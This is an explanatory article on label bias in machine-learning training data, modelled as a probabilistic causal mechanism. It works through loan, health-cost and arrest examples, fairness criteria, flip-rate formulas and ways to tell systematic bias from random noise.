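# Label bias in training data: modelling unfairly negative labels for a group as a probabilistic causal mechanism

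## What is label bias, and where does it come from?

Label bias is error in recorded outcomes that affects groups of people unequally and, on average, puts one group at a disadvantage. The term is used in machine learning, where programs learn from records of past cases to make predictions about people. If a bank's records list some reliable borrowers from one part of town as rejected, a program trained on those records will tend to reject similar people. This happens even if the developers make no programming mistakes, because they built the program to match the records.

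The program is usually a classifier. It takes in information about a person, called the features (written X), and returns a category such as "approve" or "reject", often by first computing a probability. A developer trains it on a large set of past cases whose categories are already recorded. The classifier predicts a category for each case, a formula measures how far the predictions are from the recorded categories, and an optimisation routine adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce that distance. After many rounds, and with enough data, the probability it gives for a person comes close to the share of similar people whose recorded category was positive.

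The training routine never checks the recorded labels against the facts, so researchers distinguish between two kinds of label. The true label, Y, is the outcome one wants to predict, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. The observed label, Ỹ, is what somebody recorded. Developers train on Ỹ because Y is usually expensive or impossible to get.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses "label noise" for generic disagreement between Y and Ỹ, and "label bias" for systematic errors tied to a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses "label bias" more broadly, for any outcome that researchers can only observe with measurement error. The narrower sense, in which the errors hurt one group on average, is the one that matters for fairness.

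### Two neighbourhoods

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *ProbLog4Fairness* with two loan applicants, Mary and John, who can both repay. Mary lives in a poor neighbourhood, where 10% of the people who could repay are rejected because of prejudice, so her chance of getting the loan is 0.9. John lives elsewhere and is certain to get his.

Suppose now that 1,000 people apply from each neighbourhood, that 600 in each would repay, and that the bank refuses everyone who would not.

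| | Applicants | Would repay (Y = 1) | On file as approved (Ỹ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer neighbourhood (A = 1) | 1,000 | 600 | 540 |
| Richer neighbourhood (A = 0) | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |

The variable A marks the sensitive group, the people whose labels may be biased. Here A = 1 for people in the poorer neighbourhood and A = 0 for everyone else. A label of 1 is positive, meaning favourable. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive, which is 60% for both groups in this example. In the files, however, 54% of people in the poorer neighbourhood have a positive label, compared with 60% of everyone else.

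A cut-off can magnify even a six-point distortion. Suppose 80% of applicants on modest incomes would repay, wherever they live. Loan officers wrongly refused one in ten of the creditworthy applicants from the poorer neighbourhood, so the files show only 72% of its modest-income applicants as approved (0.8 × 0.9). A classifier whose features distinguish the neighbourhoods will learn 72%. If the bank lends only at 75% or above, the classifier will reject every modest-income applicant from the poorer neighbourhood, including the 80% who would repay. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports amplification of this general kind in an experiment on medical images. Training on biased labels made the disparity between age groups worse, even though the researchers had balanced the age groups in the training data.

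Two pieces of notation make the example precise. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing among the cases where another thing holds. One writes it with a vertical bar, read as "given", and computes it by dividing:

P(E | F) = P(E and F) / P(F)

Of the 600 creditworthy applicants from the poorer neighbourhood, 540 are recorded as approved, so P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = 540/600 = 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the bias rate, β.

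The other piece is the causal graph, in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain these graphs in a 2020 comment in *Nature*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. The graph for the loan story has three nodes.

Y → Ỹ ← A

The bank's record (Ỹ) depends on both the applicant's creditworthiness (Y) and their neighbourhood (A). Without the arrow from A to Ỹ, the bank might still make mistakes, but it would make them at the same rate in every neighbourhood. The graph has no arrow from A to Y, so the neighbourhood doesn't affect who can repay, and the base rates are equal.

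Much depends on that last assumption. Kusner and Loftus point out that several different graphs can usually produce the same dataset, so the data alone cannot identify the right one. The bank's figures of 54% and 60% are consistent with equal base rates and a 10% bias, but they are equally consistent with the officers having judged everyone correctly and only 540 applicants from the poorer neighbourhood being able to repay. Choosing between these explanations requires knowledge from outside the files. Adriaensen and colleagues, for instance, assume by default that the true label does not depend on group membership.

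### A judge who undervalues a group

In the loan story, the error starts with a person's decision, and there is good evidence that this happens. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom whose applicants were assigned to loan examiners more or less at random. Strict and lenient examiners therefore saw similar applicants, and the extra applicants the lenient ones accepted were the borderline cases. If examiners held everyone to one standard, borderline loans should be equally profitable for every group. The profits differed, and by the firm's preferred measure, long-run profit, the examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants.

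The gap probably came from the examiners' incentives rather than from dislike. The firm judged them on a short-run outcome, and on that measure the bias vanished. According to Dobbie and colleagues, these incentives led examiners to turn down people who were short of ready cash but worth lending to over a longer period. The motive doesn't matter to anyone who later trains a classifier on the approvals, since the labels are wrong in the same way whatever the cause. But developers can avoid the problem by predicting a different outcome. A decision rule based on machine-learning predictions of long-run profit eliminated the bias and raised profits.

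### A stand-in for the thing itself

Label bias often arises without anyone being misjudged, because the recorded quantity is only a substitute (a "proxy label") for the outcome of interest. The best-documented case comes from American health care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, outputs and training target of a commercial risk score. Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

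The programme was meant for patients with great health needs, but the algorithm predicted health costs. Its makers had excluded race from the inputs, and similar scores corresponded to similar costs for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

The score predicted illness poorly. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the system automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8. The error came from using cost as a proxy for illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients, because of barriers to getting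 care and, the evidence suggests, the way the health system treats them once they arrive. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated Black patients' needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

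A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a condition enters the record only once a doctor has diagnosed it. Missed diagnoses among people with poorer access to care would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The laboratory results also show a gap, with Black patients having higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at a given score.

In what may be the most useful part of the study, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Patients flagged by the health-based model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, modestly less than the 16.5% for those flagged by the cost-based model. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias.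 When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same risk score fell by 84%.

### Unequal recording

A third source of label bias is in criminal justice, where courts want to know who will commit another crime but the files only show who was arrested again. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, stress that racial gaps in rearrest can come from differences in involvement in crime, differences in enforcement, or both. For drug offences, the evidence of unequal enforcement is strong. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement plays no major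 part. The size of the label bias therefore depends on which offences a dataset contains, and a single estimate for all arrest data would be misleading.

Much of the label bias in policing data comes from differences in enforcement between neighbourhoods. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. They also cite a study that estimated driving speeds from mobile-phone movements and found that ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods. The causal graph has the same shape as the one for loans, with arrows from behaviour and neighbourhood to arrest. But here a positive label is unfavourable because it means an offence, and the heavily policed group is harmed because the records omit a larger share of other groups' offences.

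### When a language model writes the labels

People have long labelled datasets of offensive speech, and their errors can depend on the speaker's dialect. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when told its likely dialect, so the labelling was partly at fault.

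Language models now do much of this labelling, and their errors are also uneven across groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on sentences with known correct labels, made by filling each of 421 templates with seven different groups so that only the target changed. All four models scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless examples, but two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than identical sentences about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models tended to explain such a sentence as personal dislike when it concerned women and as an attack on a protected group when it concerned, for example, trans people. Using a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex did not close the gap.

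The sentences are artificial and all four models come from Chinese developers, so the figures may not apply to ordinary social media posts or to other models. The design is still strong because the correct label is known and the wording is fixed. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) covers a wider range of models but has no correct labels to compare with. Of 19 models, 18 rated messages as more toxic when Törnberg rewrote them in African American Vernacular English, and all 19 rated the writers of self-introductions in that dialect as less hireable. But when only the name in the text changed, all 19 rated applicants with Black or Arab names as more hireable than those with White names. The direction of the bias can reverse depending on the cue, which is a reason to measure it before correcting for it.

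Other work looks more reassuring. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models' agreement with human annotators depended more on how much the annotators disagreed among themselves than on their demographics. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found fairly similar error rates across annotators' groups on three datasets, though on one the rate was 0.38 for Black evaluators and between 0.23 and 0.30 for the other ethnic groups. These studies examine whose opinions a model shares, while Wang and Song examine whether its labels are equally accurate for the people the text is about. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

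### Three definitions of fairness

Writing Ŷ for a classifier's prediction, researchers commonly use three criteria to compare its treatment of two groups.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who deserve a favourable prediction are equally likely to get one:

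P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal opportunity and equalized odds judge predictions against Y, which can itself result from unfair treatment. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a disabled borrower who struggles to repay a loan because employers discriminate. The bank may record the failure to repay accurately, so the injustice need not involve a label error.

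Statistical parity does not depend on Y, so anyone with the predictions and group memberships can check it. The other two criteria require true labels, but an auditor who has only Ỹ may use that instead. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the bank's files would approve 54% of applicants from the poorer neighbourhood and 60% from the richer one, so it would fail statistical parity. It would also fail equal opportunity, because its true positive rates, measured against who would really repay, would be 90% and 100%. But an auditor who used the bank's files as the true labels would calculate both rates as 100% and conclude that the classifier satisfies equal opportunity.

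## How is label bias written as a probabilistic mechanism?

The three-node graph of the loan story has no place for the features, and a classifier has nothing else to go on. With the features added, it becomes the graph that Adriaensen and colleagues use for label bias:

X → Y → Ỹ ← A

The new arrow means that an applicant's circumstances affect whether they can repay. No arrow runs directly from X to Ỹ. Assuming there is no such arrow is a strong assumption, and most of the mathematics below depends on it.

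### The flip table

The bias mechanism is P(Ỹ | Y, A), the probability of the recorded label Ỹ given the true label Y and the group A. With two possible labels and two groups, four error probabilities specify it completely, one for each combination of true label and group. f10(a) is the probability that a true positive in group a is recorded as a negative, and f01(a) is the probability that a true negative in group a is recorded as a positive. The first digit is the true label and the second is the recorded one.

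| | True positive recorded as negative | True negative recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive group (A = 1) | f10(1) | f01(1) |
| Everyone else (A = 0) | f10(0) | f01(0) |

In the loan example, f10(1) is 0.1 and the other three are zero. Subtracting each from 1 gives the probability of a correct record. A label with more than two values needs a probability for every change from one value to another, in every group. Five credit grades and two groups would need 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 probabilities, which may be one reason nearly all work in this area uses yes-or-no labels.

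### From the true probability to the observed one

An applicant with features x in group a would repay with true probability p = P(Y = 1 | x, a). A classifier trained on the bank's files instead learns q = P(Ỹ = 1 | x, a), the probability of a positive record.

A positive record is either a correct record of a true positive or a mistaken record of a true negative. The two exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

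q = P(Ỹ = 1, Y = 1 | x, a) + P(Ỹ = 1, Y = 0 | x, a)

The definition of conditional probability turns each term into a product:

q = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, x, a) × p + P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, x, a) × (1 − p)

Now the missing arrow matters. If the bank's record depends only on the true label and the group, then x has no effect on the two flip probabilities and can be dropped from them:

q = p(1 − f10) + (1 − p)f01

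Here f10 and f01 are the rates for the applicant's own group. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula for biased groups, and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives it the same way for labels that are merely noisy. The formula doesn't require equal base rates, because p is already the probability within the applicant's own group.

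Collecting the terms in p shows that the formula is a straight line:

q = f01 + (1 − f10 − f01)p

If f10 is 0.3 and f01 is 0.1, someone in the group who is certain to repay has a 0.7 chance of a positive record, and someone who is certain not to repay has a 0.1 chance. The mechanism compresses true repayment probabilities from the range 0 to 1 into the range 0.1 to 0.7.

As long as the two flip rates add up to less than one, the line slopes upwards and people within a group stay in the right order. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this for a wider family of label errors. If the rates add up to exactly one, everybody in the group has the same q, and the labels carry no information about who would repay. If they add up to more than one, the order reverses.

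Ranking applicants by q gives the correct order within each neighbourhood, but it can give the wrong order when the neighbourhoods are combined. If the bank refuses 40% of creditworthy applicants from the poorer neighbourhood, someone there with an 80% chance of repaying has a q of 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6). An applicant from the richer neighbourhood with a 50% chance of repaying has a q of 0.50 and ranks higher, despite being less likely to repay.

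### What happens to an uncorrected classifier

A classifier that aims to make as few mistakes as possible predicts a positive whenever the probability is above 0.5. After training on the bank's files, it applies that rule to q instead of p. Suppose the only errors are true positives in the sensitive group that go on file as negatives, at bias rate β. Then f10 = β and f01 = 0, so q = p(1 − β), and the classifier predicts a positive for a member of that group only if

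p > 0.5 / (1 − β)

This is a special case of a result that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove for errors in both directions, where the cut-off on p becomes (0.5 − f01) / (1 − f10 − f01). If the two flip rates are equal, as with purely random mistakes, that expression comes to 0.5 and the cut-off stays where it was. The one-sided bias moves it quite a long way:

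| Bias rate β | True probability needed for a positive prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |

Adriaensen and colleagues use a bias rate of 0.21 in one of their loan examples. At that rate, an applicant from the poorer neighbourhood needs a 63% chance of repaying to be approved, while everyone else needs 50%. Once the rate reaches one half, the classifier rejects every member of the group, including people who are certain to repay.

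The same algebra works for any cut-off. With a bias rate of 0.1, the bank that lends only at 75% or above in effect requires 0.75/0.9, or about 83%, from applicants in the poorer neighbourhood. The modest-income applicants there fall just short of that.

The bias harms only people whose true probability lies between the old cut-off and the new one. With β at 0.21, an applicant with a p of 0.9 is still accepted and an applicant with a p of 0.3 is still rejected, just as they would be without bias. The bias rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows how many people fall between the two cut-offs. Suppose every strong candidate in the group has p = 0.8 and β is 0.4. The observed rate for these candidates is 0.48, just under one half, so the classifier rejects the whole group, including all the deserving candidates, of whom the officers wrongly refused 40%.

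*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes this sudden collapse. In its model, even the best possible classifier is wrong about a fixed share of people, because the features don't fully determine the outcome. If that share is one third, two thirds of the promising-looking candidates are true positives, and a bias rate above 25% pushes the share labelled positive below one half. The paper also proves that a fairness constraint can recover the right classifier under certain conditions.

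If β is known, one can divide q by 1 − β to recover p, or leave q alone and lower the group's cut-off to 0.5(1 − β), which is 0.395 when β is 0.21. Favier and colleagues point out that the two corrections are equivalent, since rescaling the scores in a group doesn't change their order. It is harder to know β and to know that the errors follow the simple pattern.

### Whose labels flip, and in which direction

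Researchers usually set some of the four flip rates to zero, and each choice of which rates to set to zero amounts to a different account of how the unfairness arose.

In the simplest version, which Blum and Stangl call "labeling bias", only the labels of true positives in the disadvantaged group flip, from positive to negative. Their example is a hiring manager who scores some good CVs too low, perhaps without realising it. A similar problem arises in "positive and unlabelled" learning, where recorded positives are reliable but recorded negatives may include positives that nobody noticed. Menon and colleagues treat one version of this problem as the case where f01 is zero.

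An employer may also hire unqualified people from the group it prefers, so modelling favouritism requires a second label flip. Brown and Dai (2020), in *Label Bias, Label Shift*, model both errors with two rates. The first, β, is the probability that a true positive in the disadvantaged group is labelled negative. The second, written here as ρ, is the probability that a true negative in the favoured group is labelled positive. They classify earlier work by which rates are zero. On their reading, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, make the two rates equal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, adopt the same two-rate model.

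| | f10(1) | f01(1) | f10(0) | f01(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Stangl | β | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wick and colleagues | β | 0 | 0 | β |
| Brown and Dai | β | 0 | 0 | ρ |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | varies with x |
| Adriaensen and colleagues, general version | any | any | any | any |

In the data used by Fogliato and colleagues, a positive label means rearrest, so their row has to be read with "did not reoffend" as the favourable outcome. The mislabelled people are then White people who reoffended without being caught and so received the favourable label. Mainly to keep the presentation simple, Fogliato and colleagues assume that the records for Black defendants are accurate, and they extend the results to cover errors in both groups' records.

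Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine a labeller who is trying to be accurate but has biases against certain groups, rather than starting from a flip table.

The estimate of β depends on which version of the mechanism is assumed. With equal base rates and one-sided errors, the bank's approval rates of 54% and 60% give a β of 0.10. If officers also approved bad risks from the richer neighbourhood at the same rate as they rejected good risks from the poorer one, the same figures give a base rate of about 57% instead of 60%, and a β of 0.06. Choosing the wrong version will therefore overstate or understate the bias even if there is no statistical error.

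The two models also move the cut-offs differently. At a rate of 0.21, both put the disadvantaged group's cut-off at 0.63, but the one-sided model leaves the favoured group's at 0.5, while the symmetric two-sided model lowers it to 0.37. Under the two-sided model, two people from different groups with the same 50% chance of success would get opposite predictions, each 0.13 away from their group's cut-off.

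Brown and Dai tested whether such differences affect methods for making classifiers fair. On synthetic data, they flipped labels in one direction or in both, at rates from 5% to 25%. Most of the methods held up well. But the results of calibrated equalized odds, which adjusts a trained classifier's predictions to make error rates similar across groups, depended heavily on whether the flips were one-sided or two-sided and hardly at all on the flip rate. Most methods may have held up partly because the scores of true positives and true negatives were centred three standard deviations apart, which left few people close enough to the cut-off for a shift to matter.

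### When the features affect the flips

The missing arrow from X to Ỹ represents the assumption that Ỹ is conditionally independent of X given Y and A. In the loan example, this means a creditworthy applicant from the poorer neighbourhood has the same risk of being wrongly refused whether they earn a lot or a little.

This can fail. For example, a prejudiced officer may find it much easier to refuse a borderline applicant than one with a high income and a spotless record, because a borderline refusal needs no special explanation. Suppose 1,000 people from the poorer neighbourhood apply. Half are strong applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, and half are borderline applicants with a 60% chance. The officer judges the strong applicants correctly but turns away half of the borderline applicants who would repay.

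| | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | True p | Observed q | q corrected with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 450 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.125 |
| Borderline | 500 | 300 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

The officer wrongly refused 150 of the 750 creditworthy people, so the average bias rate is 0.2. An analyst who knew this rate exactly and divided every q by 0.8 would still get the wrong probabilities. The strong applicants would get an impossible probability above one. The borderline applicants, the only ones the bias affected, would get 0.375 and be rejected again.

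In this example, the problem is visible because the corrected figure is impossible. If the strong applicants had a 70% chance of repaying, the figure would be too high but plausible, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

Errors near the cut-off also do the most damage. A bias rate above 9% pushes a person with p = 0.55 below one half, but the rate must exceed 44% to do the same to a person with p = 0.9. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) reports the same tendency for label errors in general. With ten classes, the ideal classifier can withstand errors in up to 90% of the labels if they are spread evenly, but the limit can be as low as 50% if the error rate depends on the class. Even a few errors can do harm if they are concentrated around the decision boundary, and methods for handling label noise also lose accuracy in that case.

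The assumption allows creditworthy applicants from the poorer neighbourhood to run different risks, as long as the average flip rate is the same for every combination of features. For example, one officer may be far more prejudiced than another, but if the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, the flip rate averaged over officers still doesn't depend on the features. The assumption fails when the flip rate varies with something in X, or with something unrecorded that is related to X.

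If the analyst knows what drives the errors and has data on it, the formula still works when applied separately to each subgroup. In the example above, strong applicants get a bias rate of 0 and borderline ones get 0.5, and dividing 0.30 by 0.5 gives the correct 0.60. But each split adds another bias rate to determine.

Fogliato and colleagues are more cautious and let the error rate depend in any way on the features, the group and the true outcome. Assuming constant rates within each group is optional in their framework, and gives tighter results where the assumption is believable. Without it, the analysis has to allow for extreme patterns, such as all the uncaught reoffenders having the lowest risk scores. They consider such patterns unlikely, but the observed data generally can't rule them out. Favier and colleagues do assume constant rates, and concede that their results may therefore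 not perfectly fit the real world.

### Biases with a different graph

Three other problems can produce a similar gap between groups in the data. The flip table does not describe any of them, and a correction designed for label bias will generally give the wrong answer when one of them causes the gap.

**Measurement bias** affects the features, not the label. Adriaensen and colleagues give the example of a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave. Whether these women repay depends on their real job stability. In the graph, the true feature X has arrows to Y and to the recorded feature X̃, and A also has an arrow to X̃.

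Modelling label bias requires the probability of each recorded label given the true one, while measurement bias requires the reverse, the probability of each true feature given the recorded one. Suppose a woman's file shows unstable employment and there is a 30% chance that this is wrong. If the classifier gives stable workers an 80% chance of repaying and unstable workers 40%, her probability of repaying is the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. Applying a label-bias correction here would alter labels that were already correct.

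**Historical bias** covers cases like the disabled borrower's, where every record may be accurate but discrimination has lowered some people's incomes, so they really do default more often. The arrows run from A to the features and from the features to the label. There is no recording error to undo, so a "correction" has to predict what would have happened without the discrimination.

Adriaensen and colleagues show how to do this if income affects repayment in the same way in both worlds. A developer can train on the files as they are and adjust the features only when making predictions, treating an applicant partly as if they earned the higher income they might have had. This would give more opportunities to people whom discrimination has held back, but it would also mean lending to some of them despite an accurate forecast of default. Data about flip rates cannot settle whether a lender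 should do that.

A dataset can have several of these problems at once. In *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022), the sensitive attribute affects both the features and the recorded label, as when pupils with the same potential get different grades. The paper also defines label bias more broadly, as any statistical dependence between the recorded label and the sensitive attribute. This works there because the target is a true label that doesn't depend on the attribute. Where base rates really differ, the definition would count perfectly accurate records as biased.

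**Missing positives** are positive cases that never enter the dataset, a form of selection bias. Favier and colleagues suggest the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a possible example. The tax administration's system for selecting recipients for fraud checks led to false accusations against thousands of parents. Its training data relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were quicker to report foreigners, fraud by Dutch nationals would be under-represented in the data.

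Missing people affect the observed positive rate differently from label bias because they add no false negatives to the data. Among 1,000 people with p = 0.8, 800 are true positives and 200 are true negatives. If 40% of the positives are recorded as negatives, the data has 480 positives and 520 negatives, for an observed rate of 48%. If the same 40% are missing instead, the data has 480 positives and 200 negatives, for a rate of 71%. A classifier would reject everyone in the first case and accept everyone in the second.

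In general, when the file keeps a share k of the positives and all the negatives, the odds (positives divided by negatives) shrink by the factor k:

q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p)

Label bias changes the probability of a positive label linearly, while missing positives multiply its odds by a constant. Favier and colleagues use this difference to tell the two apart, assuming that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be true positives. In one of their invented datasets, positive labels go to none of the men with a bachelor's degree, three quarters of those with a master's and all of those with a doctorate. For women, the figures are none, a half and two thirds. At every level the women's rate is two thirds of the men's, as a bias rate of one third would produce. Missing positives can't explain why a third of the women with doctorates have negative labels, because if everyone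 with a doctorate is a true positive, removing some of the women would leave only positives.

The test relies on the assumption that women and men with doctorates in the dataset have no relevant unrecorded differences. If they do, the same pattern could appear without any label bias.

### What the word "causal" adds

The formula for q converts one probability into another, so it needs no causal interpretation and would hold even if nobody knew how the labels were produced. The arrows add a claim about how the labels were produced, and therefore a prediction about what would change if somebody removed the biased step and left everything else in place.

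In the loan story, removing the label bias means setting β to zero, for example by hiding applicants' addresses from the bank's officers. Three accounts fit the same loan files but predict different effects of this change. If the label-bias graph is right, approvals should rise from 540 to 600 in the poorer neighbourhood and stay the same in the richer one. Under the two-sided model, approvals in the richer neighbourhood should also fall, since some of them were undeserved. If the officers had judged everyone correctly and fewer people in the poorer neighbourhood could repay, hiding the addresses would change nothing.

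The other biases call for different interventions. Counting maternity leave as employment would change the recorded features but not who repays. Ending discrimination in hiring would change who repays, though probably only after some years. Finding missing cases would add rows to the data without changing existing labels.

Such experiments are rarely this clean. Blum and Stangl note that the people who assign labels may infer someone's group from other details, consciously or not, so hiding one field may not remove the bias. More often there is no experiment, and Fogliato and colleagues warn that conclusions from causal models of biased data may be wrong if their untested assumptions fail. Even an intervention that removed prejudice would not remove the officers' ordinary mistakes, and a measured value of f10 includes errors from both.

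## How can random noise be separated from systematic bias?

Suppose an auditor finds that 27% of the creditworthy applicants from the poorer neighbourhood have a rejection on file. Some were rejected by a prejudiced officer, and others have a rejection on file because a clerk ticked the wrong box. The individual files don't show which happened, but prejudice and clerical error produce different patterns across the flip table and call for different remedies.

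### Kinds of noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the flip rates depend on. With symmetric noise, all four rates in the flip table equal a single number, ε. A medical test with a fixed failure rate is an example. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this noise model to Angluin and Laird (1988).

Class-dependent noise mislabels truly positive examples at one rate and truly negative examples at another, but each rate is the same in every group. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (Zhu, Zhang and Ren, 2026) gives the example of annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at a fairly constant rate, whatever the picture's background.

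The rates of group-dependent noise also vary between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives the example of a disease that doctors diagnose less reliably in women. Label bias is a type of group-dependent noise, and *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) defines it as systematic label noise in a subgroup.

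Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, misclassification of a disease is non-differential when exposed and unexposed people are equally likely to get the wrong diagnosis, and differential otherwise. If "exposed" means "in the sensitive group", then symmetric and class-dependent noise are non-differential, and group-dependent noise is differential. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables* notes that differential errors can arise when researchers obtain outcome data differently for people with different exposures. Arrest records from unevenly policed neighbourhoods are an example.

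Non-differential errors tend to shrink real differences. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes studies that took hospital admissions from billing data and so counted patients who were admitted for something else and happened to test positive. This happened at similar rates in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups and made the vaccines look less effective than they were. In the notation used here, the gap between two groups' recorded positive rates equals the gap between their base rates multiplied by (1 − f10 − f01). With symmetric noise of 10%, base rates of 60% and 40% appear as 58% and 42%. If the two neighbourhoods have equal base rates, the gap stays at zero, so non-differential error can't explain the bank's 54% and 60%.

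EFSA, however, counts both kinds of misclassification as systematic error, because they would persist in an infinitely large study. Machine-learning researchers call symmetric noise random because which labels flip is a matter of chance. Both usages are reasonable, but errors that are "random" in the second sense don't average out, so a million files would still give 58% instead of 60%.

### Bias first, then noise

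One of the loan models by Adriaensen and colleagues includes both systematic bias and random noise. First, a creditworthy applicant from the poorer neighbourhood is rejected because of prejudice with probability β = 0.21. Then a random mistake reverses the recorded decision, for any applicant and in either direction, with probability ε. The model doesn't give a value for ε, so the calculation below uses 0.10.

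Of 1,000 creditworthy applicants from the poorer neighbourhood, the officers approve 790 and refuse 210. Random mistakes then turn 79 of the approvals into refusals and 21 of the refusals into approvals, which leaves 711 + 21 = 732 approvals on file. Among 1,000 creditworthy applicants from the richer neighbourhood, random mistakes are the only source of error, so 900 approvals remain. In both neighbourhoods, 10% of the people who would not repay have an approval on file.

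| | True positives on file as negative | True negatives on file as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer neighbourhood (A = 1) | 0.268 | 0.10 |
| Richer neighbourhood (A = 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Noise appears in every cell, in both directions and both groups. Bias appears as an excess in a single cell. The excess is only 0.168, less than the true bias rate of 0.21, partly because random mistakes rescue some of the applicants whom the officers wrongly refused. Adding the two routes to a recorded approval gives the exact relation:

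P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + βε = (1 − ε) − β(1 − 2ε)

The term 1 − ε is the richer neighbourhood's rate, 0.90, so one can solve for the bias:

β = (0.90 − 0.732) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.168 / 0.8 = 0.21

This calculation requires an audited sample, meaning some cases for which the auditor knows the true label as well as the recorded one. The audit supplies four rates and the model has two unknowns, so there is something left over to test the model with. The three cells at 0.10 should agree, apart from sampling error. If the true negatives have a different error rate from the richer neighbourhood's true positives, the noise is class-dependent, and the formula becomes:

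β = (f10(1) − f10(0)) / (1 − f10(0) − f01(0))

Both formulas estimate the ordinary error rate in the poorer neighbourhood from the rate in the richer one, but the two rates may differ. If clerks lose more documents from the poorer neighbourhood, and a missing document always means a refusal, the formulas will count the extra refusals as bias. These are bias in one sense, since they hurt the same people in the same way, but hiding addresses from the loan officers wouldn't prevent them.

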